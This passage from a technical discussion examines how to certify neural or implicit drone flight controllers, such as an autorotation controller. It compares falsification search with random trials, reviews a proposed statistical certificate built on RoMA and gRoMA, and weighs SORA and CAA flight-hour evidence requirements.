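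| Method | Environments tested | Control steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search, unguided | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree search, best guided version | 89 | 4,524 |

The best search needed half as many environments and 39% as much computation as random sampling. The genetic algorithm also used a score but tested slightly more environments than random sampling. This car was fairly easy to make crash. It failed in about one random environment in 182, so 299 random trials would have revealed a failure about 80% of the time. The experiment does not show whether guided search keeps its advantage when failures are a thousand times rarer.

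Falsification, which searches for conditions that make the controller crash, can show that the controller can fail but not how often it will, because the search does not sample conditions as often as they occur in service. For the same reason, a search that finds no crash gives no bound on the failure rate. For the autorotation controller, a designer could use falsification to find the hardest combinations of height, sink rate and wind, correct the design, and then run random trials on the final version to estimate its failure rate.

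### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for AI systems that requires no access to their internals. In the first stage, an authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions that the certificate will cover. In the second, the developer estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

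1. RoMA takes one input, such as a camera image, and makes many small random changes to it.
2. For each changed input, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after rescaling them, and calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause an error.
4. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

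The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no greater than δ, which guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate within the chosen conditions does not exceed δ. SORA already provides limits that could serve as δ for drones. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were within 1% of exact values and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours.

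That accuracy is of little use for very low failure rates. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system and a δ of one in a billion per hour. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73 years at a billion samples a second. It is also risky to calculate such small probabilities from a normal distribution. If the threshold for an error lies six standard deviations above the average score, the calculated rate is about one in a billion, but if the true spread is 10% larger than measured, the actual rate is 25 times higher.

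Levy and Perl acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow region of failures, that the certificate does not cover unfamiliar conditions, and that every material update requires a new certificate. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave tests on a deployed system to future work.

A designer cannot measure a flight controller's confidence in a wrong answer, because the controller outputs only a command. The designer would need another score, such as impact speed, and would have to show that it follows a normal distribution. A normal distribution seems unlikely for the autorotation controller, because simulated descents from above 30 m all ended in much the same way, while those from low heights landed harder.

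### Why a known law needs fewer tests

Conventional flight-test programmes are far too short to prove low failure rates by counting failures. They work because engineers combine them with analysis. If the control law and the aircraft's response are both linear, doubling a gust doubles the response, so one recorded response predicts many others. Engineers then use the flights mainly to check that their model is right.

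A law made of linear pieces needs more tests. With four state variables, each piece has five unknown numbers, so five well-chosen tests determine it. The law for the inverted pendulum that Karg and Lucia studied had 1,638 pieces at a horizon of ten steps, so determining it would take 8,190 tests. A closed-box tester would also have to find where each piece begins and ends. A solver with memory would need even more tests.

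Origer and colleagues make a related objection, that random simulations cannot rigorously show how a neural network will behave in a state it has never encountered. A proven limit on how fast the command can change would again make each test evidence about nearby states, but engineers would have to examine the network's internals to prove it. An explicit law has this advantage only as long as the aircraft model is accurate, as the F/A-18's falling leaf showed.

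### Is it enough for a small drone?

For low-risk drones, it is feasible to fly the required number of hours. SORA's target is one death per million hours. At SAIL III, a falling drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, so the controller's record has to support a rate of only one loss of control in 1,000 hours.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also lets operators build up this evidence in service. Its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* gives the example of an operator who starts by flying at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the CAA may allow flights at SAIL III over up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, if the other operating conditions stay the same. Several operators can combine their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. For SAIL IV, the CAA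 asks for 30,000 hours.

The same guidance warns that operating hours do not allow an accurate analysis of software, and recommends methods such as model checking or development assurance, in proportion to the SAIL. EASA also accepts the hours as only part of the evidence on equipment and systems. These precautions are reasonable, because a software fault may appear only under one rare combination of inputs. But every loss of control during those hours counts, whatever its cause, so up to SAIL III the hours are good evidence about an implicit control law that stays unchanged and is used in the conditions tested.

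Flight hours are much weaker evidence about an emergency controller than about one that runs throughout the flight. If the engine fails once in 1,000 hours, a 3,000-hour programme will contain about three autorotations. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the designer would need 299, which would take about 300,000 hours. The CAA therefore recommends deliberately causing failures to test systems that act only after something has gone wrong. The designer would still need about ten times the 30 activations that EASA requires for the smaller autorotation credit, with starting heights and winds that match those of real engine failures.
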